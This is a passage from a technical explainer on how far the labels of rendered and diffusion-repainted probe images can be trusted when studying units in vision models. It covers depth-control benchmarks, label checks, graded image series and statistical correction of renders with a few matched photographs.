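| Photographs of celebrities | (no diffusion model) | 4.70 |

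The paper sometimes mixes up the names of the two middle versions. One figure caption labels both "Unleashed", and one passage describes "Tempered" as essentially unconstrained. The table follows the definitions in the method section.

The full hybrid closes 68% of the gap between the renders and the photographs, and text alone closes 78%. So tying the image to the render reduced realism only slightly, at least to human raters. The difference between their ratings, 3.98 and 4.19, may even be noise, since the paper doesn't report the number of raters or a margin of error. Repasky and colleagues suggest that the text-only images did better because they were more varied. The photographs had a similar advantage, with more varied poses and some famous faces.

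Most of the gain in the full hybrid must come from fine detail such as skin and hair, because the layout and main colours are settled before the last fifth of the process begins. An experimenter who needs the scene file to stay accurate can therefore try a low denoising strength first.

### Drawn wrongly or read wrongly

Repasky and colleagues used the images mainly to study CLIP models. For each factor, a model had to choose the right caption from a list, such as one with a caption for each hair colour. Across eight CLIP models, accuracy was higher on the full hybrids than on the renders for almost every factor. This test can't show that the hybrids kept the factors intact.

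Let a be the share of pictures that really show the intended value, r the share of those for which CLIP picks the right caption, and w the share of the other pictures for which CLIP picks it anyway. Then

accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · w.

With w = 0, an accuracy of 0.6 could mean that every picture has the right hair colour and CLIP recognises it 60% of the time, or that CLIP never makes a mistake and 40% of the pictures have the wrong hair colour. In a render a is 1, so the accuracy is r. A hybrid can't improve on a = 1, so its higher accuracy normally means that CLIP recognises the hair colour more reliably.

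The exception is when w is high, which seems to be the case for the colour results. The two versions with less conditioning beat the full hybrid on shirt and tie colour but did worse on hair and beard colour. In many of their pictures, the colours of the shirt, hair and background had bled into one another. Repasky and colleagues point out that a shirt fills more of the picture than hair does. If red spreads from the shirt to everything else, CLIP will easily pick "red shirt", and the intended hair colour will be lost. The higher accuracy for shirts would then result from poor control.

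One small CLIP model recognised a full beard in about 30% of the text-only images but in almost none of the renders, although the beard was certainly present there. It also recognised almost none in the full hybrids, but because it missed the beards in the renders, we can't tell from this whether the hybrids have them.

Age is harder to interpret. The same model labelled almost none of the 70-year-olds in the renders as 70, about 80% of those drawn from text, 70% of those drawn with maps and 20% of those in the full hybrids. The full hybrid may have copied smooth skin from a render that never looked 70. If so, the diffusion model followed the render and the label was already doubtful, because the age in a scene file only records which preset someone chose, unlike a camera angle, which is a measurement.

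In a harder test, CLIP had to pick from 100 candidates a caption that described all the factors except camera angle. Both versions with less conditioning beat the full hybrid, which still beat the renders. Repasky and colleagues take this as a hint that the mixing of colours begins in the CLIP encoding of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses this kind of encoding, so its pictures may match their captions in CLIP's terms even when the colours are in the wrong places, which makes a CLIP score a poor measure of generators that rely on CLIP.

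To find a, someone has to look at a sample of the pictures or measure the colour directly. The renderer's hair mask shows where to measure, if the generated hair stays inside it.

### Less regular differences

Repasky and colleagues also used the equivariance measure from PUG. It applies the same factor change to two images and takes the cosine between the resulting shifts in their embeddings. The cosine was high for every factor in the renders and clearly lower in all three diffusion versions. Of those three, the full hybrid usually scored highest, though not for age and gender.

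A lower cosine needn't mean that the diffusion model got the factor wrong. Write each shift as v = u + n, where u is the effect of the factor and n is the effect of everything else that happened to change, such as a fold in the shirt. If n points in unrelated directions for different people, the expected cosine is about

|u|² / (|u|² + |n|²).

If the factor's effect u and the random change n have the same length, the cosine is 0.5, even though the hair changed correctly from blue to red every time. Averaging the embeddings of eight seeds before subtracting would reduce |n|² to an eighth and raise the cosine to 0.89. If the cosine stayed low after this averaging, the factor's effect would differ from face to face. The published results average the cosines instead, which does not remove the random changes.

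Each render in the dataset has a hybrid with the same factor values, so the dataset can also be used to test whether repainting shifts every face's embedding in the same direction. Among CLIP models trained on the same data, the shifts were more consistent in larger models. But among three models with the same architecture and different training data, the shifts were less consistent in those with higher ImageNet accuracy. The number of models is small, but the results suggest that a correction for repainting measured on one vision model won't work for another.

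There is better evidence that repainting preserves outlines. Repasky and colleagues trained networks to segment faces, using the renderer's masks as labels, and tested them on photographs that people had segmented by hand. Networks trained on hybrids beat those trained on renders under all three training schemes. If repainting had moved the hair and faces far from their masks, the labels would have been wrong and the networks would have performed worse. Shifts of a few pixels could still have gone unnoticed.

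### When the map is too faithful

A diffusion model can also follow a depth or normal map too closely. Repasky and colleagues replaced their detailed assets with a crude hair mesh, a simplified body and plain single-colour materials. Facets were then visible in both maps and in the finished pictures, and using either map alone was enough to produce them in the pictures. Lowering the weights of the maps or raising the denoising strength removed the facets, but the pictures then matched the intended factors less closely.

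Free 3D models of buses are often crude, so an experimenter may face the same choice. With full weights, the bus keeps its angle but also its angular wheel arches, which may activate a unit that responds to straight edges. With lower weights, the arches become round but the angle is less certain. Buying a better mesh avoids the problem but brings back one of the costs the diffusion model was meant to remove. The chosen weights should stay the same along the whole curve.

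### Reading the map back from the picture

Researchers usually measure control by recovering the map from the finished picture. For depth, the procedure is as follows.

1. Give the generator a depth map m and a prompt, and let it draw an image x.
2. Run a depth estimator D, a separate vision model, on x to get a new map D(x).
3. Compare the two maps pixel by pixel. With depth on a scale from 0 to 255, the usual score is the root-mean-square error, √(mean of (D(x) − m)²).

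Segmentation and edge maps need other estimators and scores, but the principle is the same. In a perfect world the error would be zero when the picture matches the map. In practice it has two parts:

D(x) − m = [d(x) − m] + e(x).

Here d(x) is the depth a careful viewer would see in the picture, and e(x) is the estimator's error. If the mismatch and the estimator's error are unrelated, their squares add, so a total error of 28.3 could come from a mismatch of 20 and an estimator error of 20.

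The scores are also partly circular. Most tests of depth control use MultiGen-20M, a large collection of photographs with maps. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, note that its depth and edge maps come from the same estimators later used for scoring. The original photographs therefore get a perfect score, even where the estimator was wrong. If the estimator mistakes a mural for a real street, the map will contain a street, and a picture of a real street will match the map better than an accurate picture of the mural.

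Training a generator to improve its score makes this worse. *ControlNet++* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains one this way by adding a little noise to a training photograph, letting the generator remove it in one step, estimating the map of the result, and adjusting the ControlNet to reduce the difference from the original map. The generator could improve its score by following the map more accurately or by producing patterns that the estimator misreads as matching it.

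For depth and segmentation, Li and colleagues trained with one estimator and scored with a different, stronger one. For edge maps they had to use the same estimator for both, so the edge results are the least trustworthy.

One of their tests shows why the choice matters. They trained with three segmentation models of different quality and scored all the results with a fourth, stronger one. The score, out of 100, is the average overlap between the regions in the two maps.

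| Model used in training | Its own accuracy on photographs | Score of the trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ControlNet) | | 32.55 |
| DeepLabv3 with MobileNetV2 | 34.02 | 31.96 |
| FCN with ResNet-101 | 39.91 | 40.44 |
| UperNet with ResNet-50 | 42.05 | 43.64 |

Training with the weakest model did not improve scores from the stronger judge, though the generator may well have learned to produce images that the weakest model scores highly.

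Two other results suggest that the gain from the best model is real. When twenty people chose the picture that best matched its segmentation map, they picked ControlNet++'s 76.8% of the time and ControlNet's 16.7%. Li and colleagues also added generated pictures, paired with the original human-drawn labels, to the photographs used to train a small segmentation network. Pictures from ControlNet made almost no difference, while those from ControlNet++ raised the network's score by 1.76 points.

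A rendered scene avoids some of the circularity because its depth is known exactly. The experimenter can first run the estimator on the plain render. Most estimators give only relative depth, but once the experimenter adjusts for this, any error on the render comes from the estimator. If the error is 20 on the render and 28.3 on the hybrid, the repainting accounts for about √(28.3² − 20²) = 20. This assumes that the estimator is about as accurate on renders as on hybrids, which the experimenter would have to check with a second estimator.

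A low average error doesn't show that the bus is at the right angle, because the error is averaged over the whole picture. A door on the wrong side of the bus hardly changes the average, far less than a hill that is too high behind it.

### Depth errors from 2024 to 2026

*Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tabulates the scores of several methods, with the CPO figures taken from Lyu and colleagues. It also tests three general image editors with no special training for maps. Each editor receives the depth map as an ordinary picture, with an instruction to turn it into a photograph.

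| Method | Depth error, 0–255 (lower is better) | Overlap with segmentation map (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ControlNet | 35.90 | 32.55 |
| ControlNet++ | 28.32 | 43.64 |
| CPO | 27.49 | 44.81 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 33.83 | 46.24 |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 36.50 | 46.37 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 37.55 | 45.82 |

An error of 35.90 is 14% of the full depth range, and an error of 27.49 is 11%. For segmentation, the ceiling is about 55, the scoring model's score on the original photographs.

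CPO trains the generator to tell a good map from a slightly wrong one. For each photograph, the right map c⁺ is the original, and the wrong map c⁻ is the one that an estimator recovers from a generated picture. The generator predicts the noise ε in a noisy version of the photograph once with each map, and training lowers

‖ε − ε̂(c⁺)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(c⁻)‖²,

where ε̂ is the prediction. The photograph is the same in both terms, so differences in colour or style can't affect the comparison. The method also works at every noise level, while ControlNet++ trains only at low noise, when most of the layout is already settled.

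CPO's largest gain was for body pose. On photographs of people, ControlNet scored 72.53 out of 100, CPO scored 87.98, and the original photographs scored 92.54. For depth, CPO's improvement over ControlNet++ is small, and people may not be able to see it. Fifteen annotators compared 25 sets of depth-controlled pictures and chose CPO 175 times (46.67%) and ControlNet++ 151 times (40.27%), a difference that could be due to chance.

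An experimenter can gain more than that by changing a setting. When Lyu and colleagues lowered the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt affects the picture, from 7.5 to 4, CPO's depth error fell from 27.49 to 25.98. Raising the weight of the map seems less promising, since Li and colleagues found that it didn't improve control in ControlNet and could badly distort the picture. ControlNet also followed the map poorly when the prompt was empty or contradicted the map. Probe images often pair a map with an unlikely prompt, so their errors may be larger than those measured on the benchmark.

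On depth, only Qwen-Image-Edit beat the original ControlNet, and none of the editors came close to ControlNet++. On segmentation, all three editors beat both ControlNet++ and CPO. The comparison isn't quite even, because the editors were given more detailed captions for the segmentation test, and Yang and colleagues observed that richer captions make a large difference. For depth, the editors generated larger images than the other methods, though shrinking them didn't change the overall result. General editors can therefore put things in the right places, but a ControlNet with extra training is still the better choice when exact shape matters.

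### Painted mugs, shoes and T-shirts

The benchmarks use maps from photographs, but Lips and wyffels (2024) started from rendered scenes. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Texturing Synthetic Data*, they tested whether a diffusion model textures these scenes better than choosing materials at random. They placed 3D mugs, shoes and T-shirts on a table and made 5,000 images of each kind of object in two ways. In one set, the renderer covered the object and the table with random textures and added a 360-degree photograph as the background. In the other, Stable Diffusion 1.5 painted the scene from its depth map and a prompt.

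Both sets kept the scene file's labels, which mark the object's outline and a few keypoints, such as the handle of a mug or the heel of a shoe. Lips and wyffels trained one model to find the keypoints and another to find the outline, then tested them on photographs. They also tried two variants of the diffusion method. One used no depth map and filled in the object and background regions. The other painted the table and the object separately, then pasted the object on top.

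| Training images | Keypoint error (lower is better): mugs / shoes / T-shirts | Outline score (higher is better): mugs / shoes / T-shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.7 / 33.7 / 25.6 | 0.97 / 0.88 / 0.87 |
| Random textures | 18.3 / 13.4 / 37.9 | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.75 |
| Diffusion with depth map | 17.4 / 19.6 / 45.8 | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.93 |
| Diffusion without depth map | 26.3 / 48.0 / 95.2 | 0.30 / 0.42 / 0.43 |
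| Table and object painted separately | 20.9 / 19.3 / 38.3 | 0.96 / 0.91 / 0.71 |

Lips and wyffels conclude that diffusion textures are no better overall than random ones, although they look more realistic. Without the depth map, the diffusion model changed the objects so much that the labels no longer fitted them.

The diffusion images with a depth map did slightly or clearly better on all three outlines, but clearly worse on the keypoints of shoes and T-shirts. This fits a diffusion model that keeps the overall shape but moves small parts. Lips and wyffels noticed slightly altered mug handles, and changes to objects that were small in the picture. But the vision models may also have learned from artefacts such as blurred backgrounds. Pasting the object onto the table guarantees a correct outline but gave lower outline scores, so these scores must depend on how the pictures look as well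 as on whether the labels are right.

In a third variant, the diffusion model painted the object first and filled in the background afterwards. It sometimes extended the object into the background to smooth the transition, and the outline scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.75. Leaving a margin around the object didn't solve the problem, so an experimenter who keeps a finished bus and repaints only the street should check the length of the bus afterwards.

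Colours also leaked between objects. In one example, the diffusion model mixed up the two descriptions in a prompt for a red mug on a blue table. The best weight for the depth map also varied between the three kinds of object, so a weight tuned on buses may not suit taxis.

### Repainted game scenes

Newer editors can repaint a whole game scene without any maps. *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (Pasios, 2026) tested this on 2,126 images from Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates five driving scenes from KITTI, a collection of real street photographs. It also used 456 aerial views from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

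Pasios gave FLUX.2 Klein, an image editor from January 2026, each picture and a prompt to make it photorealistic while leaving every object in place. REGEN, a network trained on pictures from a driving simulator, shifted the look of each picture towards KITTI or Cityscapes, both collections of street photographs. Pasios also ran the two models in sequence and used CMMD to measure how far each set of results was from the real photographs. CMMD compares the CLIP features of two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more alike.

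| Sets compared | Original images | After FLUX.2 Klein | After REGEN | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI 2 and KITTI | 3.73 | 2.49 | 2.73 | 1.78 |
| Virtual KITTI 2 and Cityscapes | 4.81 | 4.56 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Game and KITTI | 6.32 | 5.67 | 4.73 | 3.96 |
| Game and Cityscapes | 6.33 | 5.33 | 4.86 | 4.33 |

The first row is the most informative because its synthetic and real pictures show the same scenes. Running both programs halved the distance in that row. In the other rows the scenes differ too, so even perfect realism wouldn't bring the distance to zero.

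To check the labels, Pasios ran a segmentation model on Virtual KITTI 2 and an object detector on the game pictures, and compared their predictions with the engines' labels. Segmentation scored 52.18% on the original pictures, 53.41% on the KITTI versions and 55.94% on the Cityscapes versions. Detection scored 48.20% on the originals, 49.10% on the KITTI versions and 47.70% on the Cityscapes versions. Pasios concludes that the repainted images still match their labels.

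That is probably true of large objects, but the test has the same weakness as the CLIP scores. The segmentation model learned from Cityscapes photographs, so it should do better on pictures that resemble them. If the new look alone raised the score to 60%, and the repainting made 7% of the correct answers wrong, the result would still be about 56%. Pasios tested the labels only for the two programs together, so their separate effects are unknown.

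Pasios reports that FLUX.2 Klein strongly changed geometry and materials even though the prompt explicitly forbade changes to geometry, so an instruction to preserve the scene evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Rounder wheels on a car are an improvement when the images are used to train a street-scene detector, but in a probe image they change the shape being tested, and any measurement of the unit's response to the old shape no longer applies.

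### Which labels still hold

These results suggest how far to trust each entry in the scene file after a diffusion model repaints the scene, guided by depth and normal maps.

| Factor | Is the scene file still right? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Position, size and outline of a large object | usually | outline against the renderer's mask |
| Viewpoint | roughly, but front and back may swap | a sample of pictures at each angle |
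| Small parts, and objects that are small in the picture | often doubtful | enlarged crops |
| Colour | only if the process starts from a coloured render at low strength | average colour inside the mask |
| Material and lighting | no | people's judgements, or treat as unknown |
| Scenery with no 3D model | there is no entry to trust | what the picture actually shows |

The entry for viewpoint is the least certain. The depth scores and segmentation tests suggest that objects stay roughly where they should, but none of these studies measured how many degrees an object had turned. BLURD varied the camera angle by only 20 degrees in total, and faces are among the most common subjects in training photographs. Results for unusual views can be much worse, as in 3D-DST, where about a quarter of the images failed to match their prompt or their edge map.

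Material and lighting may become controllable. *DiffusionRenderer* (2025) describes a video diffusion model that takes G-buffers as input, the per-pixel maps of surface properties that renderers compute when producing an image. The model can relight a scene and edit its materials. A recorded roughness or light direction would then at least influence the picture, though someone would still have to measure how accurately the picture matches it.

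The checks should cover each value of a factor separately. If someone inspects 60 pictures at one angle and finds no errors, the true error rate at that angle is probably below 5%. Spreading the 60 pictures over ten angles gives much weaker evidence about each one, because an overall error rate of 2% could mean that a fifth of the head-on buses are wrong and all the others are right.

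## Matching and combining image sources for a given claim

Which images an experimenter should use depends on which errors would undermine the claim being tested. An image that shows a school bus ten degrees off its intended angle spoils a tuning curve for viewpoint, but the error hardly matters for the claim that a unit responds to school buses.

| Claim about the unit | What the images must provide | Source to start with |
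|---|---|---|
| It prefers side views to front views | exact angles, with the rest fixed | renders |
| It responds less in dim light | known light sources and correct shadows | renders |
| It responds to curly coats | many animals, materials and settings | generated images |
| It responds to a bus only on a street | a fixed bus and a believable street | hybrid images |
| It responds to edges tilted by 45 degrees | exact orientation and spacing | drawn patterns |

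Testing a claim about an open-ended category such as "curly coat" requires varied images more than exact control over values. Two hundred images generated from 20 different prompts are a better test of that claim than one excellent 3D poodle rendered in 200 poses.

A claim about an object in its context needs both control and breadth. Here are some responses from a second invented unit.

| | Street | Plain grey background |
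|---|---|---|
| Bus | 10 | 4 |
| No bus | 2 | 1 |

The street raises the response by 6 when the bus is present and by 1 when it is absent, so 5 of the increase depends on having both. A depth map keeps the size and angle of the bus nearly the same in both settings. All four images should come from the same process so that a constant domain gap cancels in the subtraction.

### Drawn patterns for early layers

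In many convolutional networks, a unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small patch and replaces a negative result with zero. The weights determine its response to every possible patch, so an experimenter can simply read them. A few layers further up that no longer works, but a drawn grating is still a practical probe. Its brightness at each point is

L(x, y) = L₀ [1 + c · cos(2πν(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)],

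where L₀ is the average brightness, c the contrast, ν the number of stripes per unit of distance, θ the orientation and φ the position of the stripes. A short program sets all five values exactly, with no mesh or prompt.

Generated pictures work less well for early visual areas. Lad and colleagues measured how similar each pair of neurons was, first using photographs and then using pictures generated from the neurons' descriptions. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1, where exact orientation and spacing matter more.

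Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared two kinds of generated image in live macaques. A neuron's firing rate guided simultaneous searches through the images of two generators: DeePSim, which makes texture-like patterns without whole objects, and BigGAN, which makes photograph-like objects. A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly.

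| Area | Successful searches, textures | Successful searches, objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

When Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on convolutional networks, the texture generator, DeePSim, produced stronger responses than BigGAN in every layer they tested, including the final classification layer. This suggests that even late units can respond strongly without pictures of objects. DeePSim can reproduce a wider range of images than BigGAN, which may explain some of its lead. Still, anyone testing a late unit for "school bus" should include some patches of yellow and black texture with no bus in them.

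### Measuring factors instead of setting them

If a generator can't set a factor reliably, the experimenter can measure it in the image and use the measurement as the label. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues did this in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) with faces from StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a portrait.

1. People rated a large sample of generated faces for attributes such as skin tone, hair length and age.
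2. For each attribute, a linear model found the direction in the space of vectors along which the ratings changed most.
3. Moving along two or more of these directions produced grids of matched faces, for example five hair lengths by five skin tones.
4. People then rated every face in the grids, and the analysis used these ratings instead of the intended values.

The last step matters because the directions are not independent. Moving towards longer hair may also make a face look more feminine, and the ratings show that. Balakrishnan and colleagues mostly avoided using a trained classifier for the ratings because its biases would have entered the labels.

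The errors of two gender classifiers seemed to depend on gender and skin colour when tested on photographs of members of parliament, but on the grids they depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the photographs had short hair, so an effect of hair length could be mistaken for an effect of skin colour.

Human ratings are expensive at scale. A later project, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), collected 555,000 annotations for 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces. Programs cost less but may be too coarse. *Orient Anything V2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates which way an object faces. Its median error was between 15 and 36 degrees on five collections of real images. On another collection, it picked the correct one of eight horizontal directions 86.4% of the time. A model this accurate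 could sort generated buses into front, side and rear views, but could not place them on a ten-degree scale.

Errors in measured values also do more harm than equally large errors in set values. Suppose a unit's response rises in a straight line by 8 from head-on to side-on. If hybrid buses miss their set angles at random, the misses average out at each setting and the line keeps its slope. If an estimator instead reads the angles off the pictures with random errors, the slope shrinks by the factor

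var(true angle) / (var(true angle) + var(error)).

The most extreme readings are partly due to error, so the true angles in those pictures are less extreme. Angles spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees have a variance of 675, and an error with a standard deviation of 20 degrees has a variance of 400. The error therefore multiplies the slope by 675/(675 + 400), or 0.63, and the rise of 8 looks like a rise of 5. Measuring a second sample by hand gives the size of the error, and dividing the measured slope by the factor corrects it.

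### Graded series without a named factor

Testing a claim that a unit tolerates small changes of any kind requires a series of pictures that differ from a starting picture by increasing amounts. In *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion*, Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2024) made such series for 108 scenes, each showing one main object, such as a fish on a coral reef.

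1. Stable Diffusion XL drew 60 pictures from one prompt, each from different starting noise.
2. From these, the researchers chose two that were typical of the set and similar to each other.
3. They computed 200 intermediate grids of noise between the two starting grids, and the generator drew a picture from each with the same prompt.
4. They kept ten pictures at roughly even distances from the first, as measured by LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a vision network.

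The third step uses spherical interpolation. For starting grids z₁ and z₂ with an angle Ω between them, the grid at position t is

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) · z₁ + sin(tΩ) · z₂] / sin Ω.

A plain average of two independent noise grids would not work as well, because it has only half their variance and the generator is designed for noise with full variance.

Pettini and colleagues checked the order by asking 1,113 people which of two pictures was more like a third. They rearranged the series to follow the order from these judgements, which had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the LPIPS order. In a memory test with 240 other people, a remembered picture was harder to tell from its neighbours in the series than from more distant pictures.

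Some series still jumped visibly with 1,000 intermediate steps, and 12.4% of the pictures had defects and needed replacing. Giraffes were the worst case, often with the wrong number of legs. More importantly for probing, nobody controls what changes along a series. A fish may turn, change colour and move closer to the coral all at once. A response that stays level along the series is good evidence of tolerance, but if the response falls, we can't tell which change mattered. LPIPS values also aren't comparable between scenes, so a steeper fall for fish than for chairs may mean only that the fish changed more.

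Another kind of series applies image-to-image diffusion to one photograph at increasing strengths. Neuroscientists have shown such series to anaesthetised macaques while recording from V2, the area after V1. As a control, they added white noise to the same photographs, matched for the size of the change in pixels. The pattern of activity across neurons moved away from the original pattern faster with the diffusion images than with the noisy ones, while the overall strength of the activity changed only modestly. Equal changes in pixels therefore don't produce equal changes in neural responses, and probably don't in the responses of a model's units either.

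### Correcting renders with a few photographs

Renders are easy to produce in large numbers, but matching photographs are scarce. A standard statistical method combines the two by using the photographs to estimate the error the renders introduce. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version for scientists who have many machine predictions and a few real measurements. They note that for estimating an average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" long used in survey sampling. Nobody appears to have published an application to probe images, so the following example is an illustration.

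Let r be a unit's response to a render and p its response to a photograph of the same scene. With N renders and n matched pairs, the estimated average for photographs is

(1/N) Σⱼ rⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − rᵢ),

and its standard error is

√(s_d² / n + s_r² / N),

where s_r is the standard deviation of the responses to renders and s_d that of the differences p − r. The first sum runs over renders outside the pairs.

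Suppose 10,000 renders of a yellow bus give an average response of 5. In 50 matched pairs of a render and a photograph, the response to the photograph is 2 higher on average, so the estimated average for photographs is 7. If the standard deviation is 3 for the responses and 1 for the paired differences, the standard error of this estimate is √(1/50 + 9/10,000) = 0.14. With the 50 photographs alone, it would be 3/√50 = 0.42, and about 430 photographs would be needed to match the precision of the combined estimate.

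The standard error depends on how much the domain gap varies from pair to pair, not on its size. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3 across pairs, the standard error is 0.43 and the renders have added no precision. Making more renders doesn't help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

#### Giving the renders less weight

When renders and photographs both have a standard deviation of 3, differences with a standard deviation of 3 mean that the two responses have a correlation ρ of 0.5. The renders then still carry some information, but the simple formula trusts them too much. The method of control variates multiplies the correction by a weight λ:

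p̄ + λ(r̄_all − r̄_pairs).

Here p̄ is the average for the photographs, r̄_pairs the average for their matched renders and r̄_all the average for the large set. At λ = 0 this is the photographs' average, and at λ = 1 it is the earlier estimate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance for the best λ:

(s_p² / n) · (1 − ρ² · N / (N + n)),

where s_p is the standard deviation for photographs. With ρ = 0.5 the best λ is about 0.5 and the standard error falls from 0.42 to 0.37, a modest gain where the simple formula gave none.

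The experimenter has to estimate λ from the same few pairs. *PPI++* (2023) adds such a weight to prediction-powered inference and claims that the resulting intervals always improve on those from the real measurements alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples. With normally distributed data, the renders help only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or 0.14 for 50 pairs. Using the same pairs to choose λ and to compute the error also tends to make the intervals too narrow. Splitting the pairs in half and using each half to choose the weight for the other fixes this, but raises the minimum correlation to 0.21.

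#### Results from cars and robots

The nearest real applications test machines instead of units in a vision model. Luo and colleagues combined real drives with simulations reconstructed from driving records, and also tested a four-legged robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and simulated the same trials (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, 2025).

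| Test | Correlation of real and simulated results | Benefit of the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Car, distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | 138 real drives do the work of 807 |
| Robot arm, trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, general model, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% fewer |
| Robot arm, general model, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |
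| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 0.07 | almost none |

The third and fourth rows concern the same robot and simulator, but leaving out one difficult starting position removed the benefit. A simulator that is useful for one question may therefore be no help with a narrower one. Renders might likewise predict how a unit's response varies between buses and teapots but not how it varies among buses.

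For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model on 50 of their 200 pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. The correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.62. An experimenter could similarly predict a vision model's response to a photograph from its response to the render and the object's angle and material. This would correct for a domain gap that varies with angle or material.

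#### Which photographs to take

The pairs must be a random sample of the scenes in the large set. Suppose the renders cover all angles evenly, but the photographs come from the web and mostly show buses from the front. The correction will then be based mostly on front views but also applied to side views, where the gap may be different. One solution is to draw 50 scenes at random from the list and build them, as Leclerc and colleagues did in their studio. Another is to start from photographs and reconstruct the scenes. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does this for robot tests with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs.

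Each unit needs its own correction, since the gap that Sen Sarma and colleagues measured differed between units. This adds little computation, because the same 50 pairs work for every unit.

### The school bus in three stages

The earlier tests of the school-bus unit each used one image source and arrived at the description "long yellow vehicles". A staged test uses each source for what it does best. As before, all the numbers are invented.

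The first stage looks for candidate descriptions, so the pictures should be varied, and some can be wrong. The experimenter starts from the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, writes a few dozen prompts for things that share some property with a school bus, and generates 20 pictures of each. The activation rate that Ji and colleagues used in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* is enough to sort the results. Buses and yellow goods trains activate the unit as before, but so do yellow shipping containers on a quay, with an average response of 8. This adds a new candidate, "long yellow object".

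The second stage separates the two candidates, which requires control over the image content. A container and a train differ in many ways, including wheels and surroundings, so the experimenter renders plain yellow boxes with and without wheels. The yellow area is the same in every picture, so boxes that are shorter from end to end are also taller.

| | Short box | Long box |
|---|---|---|
| With wheels | 3 | 9 |
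| Without wheels | 2 | 8 |

Length adds 6 in both rows and wheels add 1 in both columns, so whether the object is a vehicle has little effect on the unit's response. Standing the long box on its end lowers the response to 2, so the length has to be horizontal. This also explains the weak response to the yellow front door, which is long but upright.

The third stage tests whether the result holds outside the renderer. Before looking at any more responses, the experimenter writes down what the description "horizontally long yellow object" predicts. The experimenter then uses a depth map of the long box to guide a diffusion model in drawing a container, a market stall and a caravan in several settings, and the responses stay between 7 and 9. Blue versions of each, checked for colour inside the box's outline, produce responses of about 1. The experimenter uses fifty matched photographs to correct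 the average from the renders, as described above.

Finally, the experimenter looks for things the description has missed, which only photographs that nobody chose for the purpose can reveal. The experimenter finds all the photographs in a large collection that activate the unit above a set level, excludes those used in the first stage, draws 200 of the rest at random, and has people judge which descriptions fit.

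| Description | Photographs it fits, of 200 |
|---|---|
| School bus | 70 |
| Long yellow vehicle | 130 |
| Horizontally long yellow object | 184 |

The description "school bus" fitted all 15 of the strongest photographs but only about a third of this wider sample. Of the 16 photographs that the best description doesn't cover, 12 show long orange objects, such as barriers at roadworks. The next step is to render the long box in a series of hues from yellow to red and find where the response drops.
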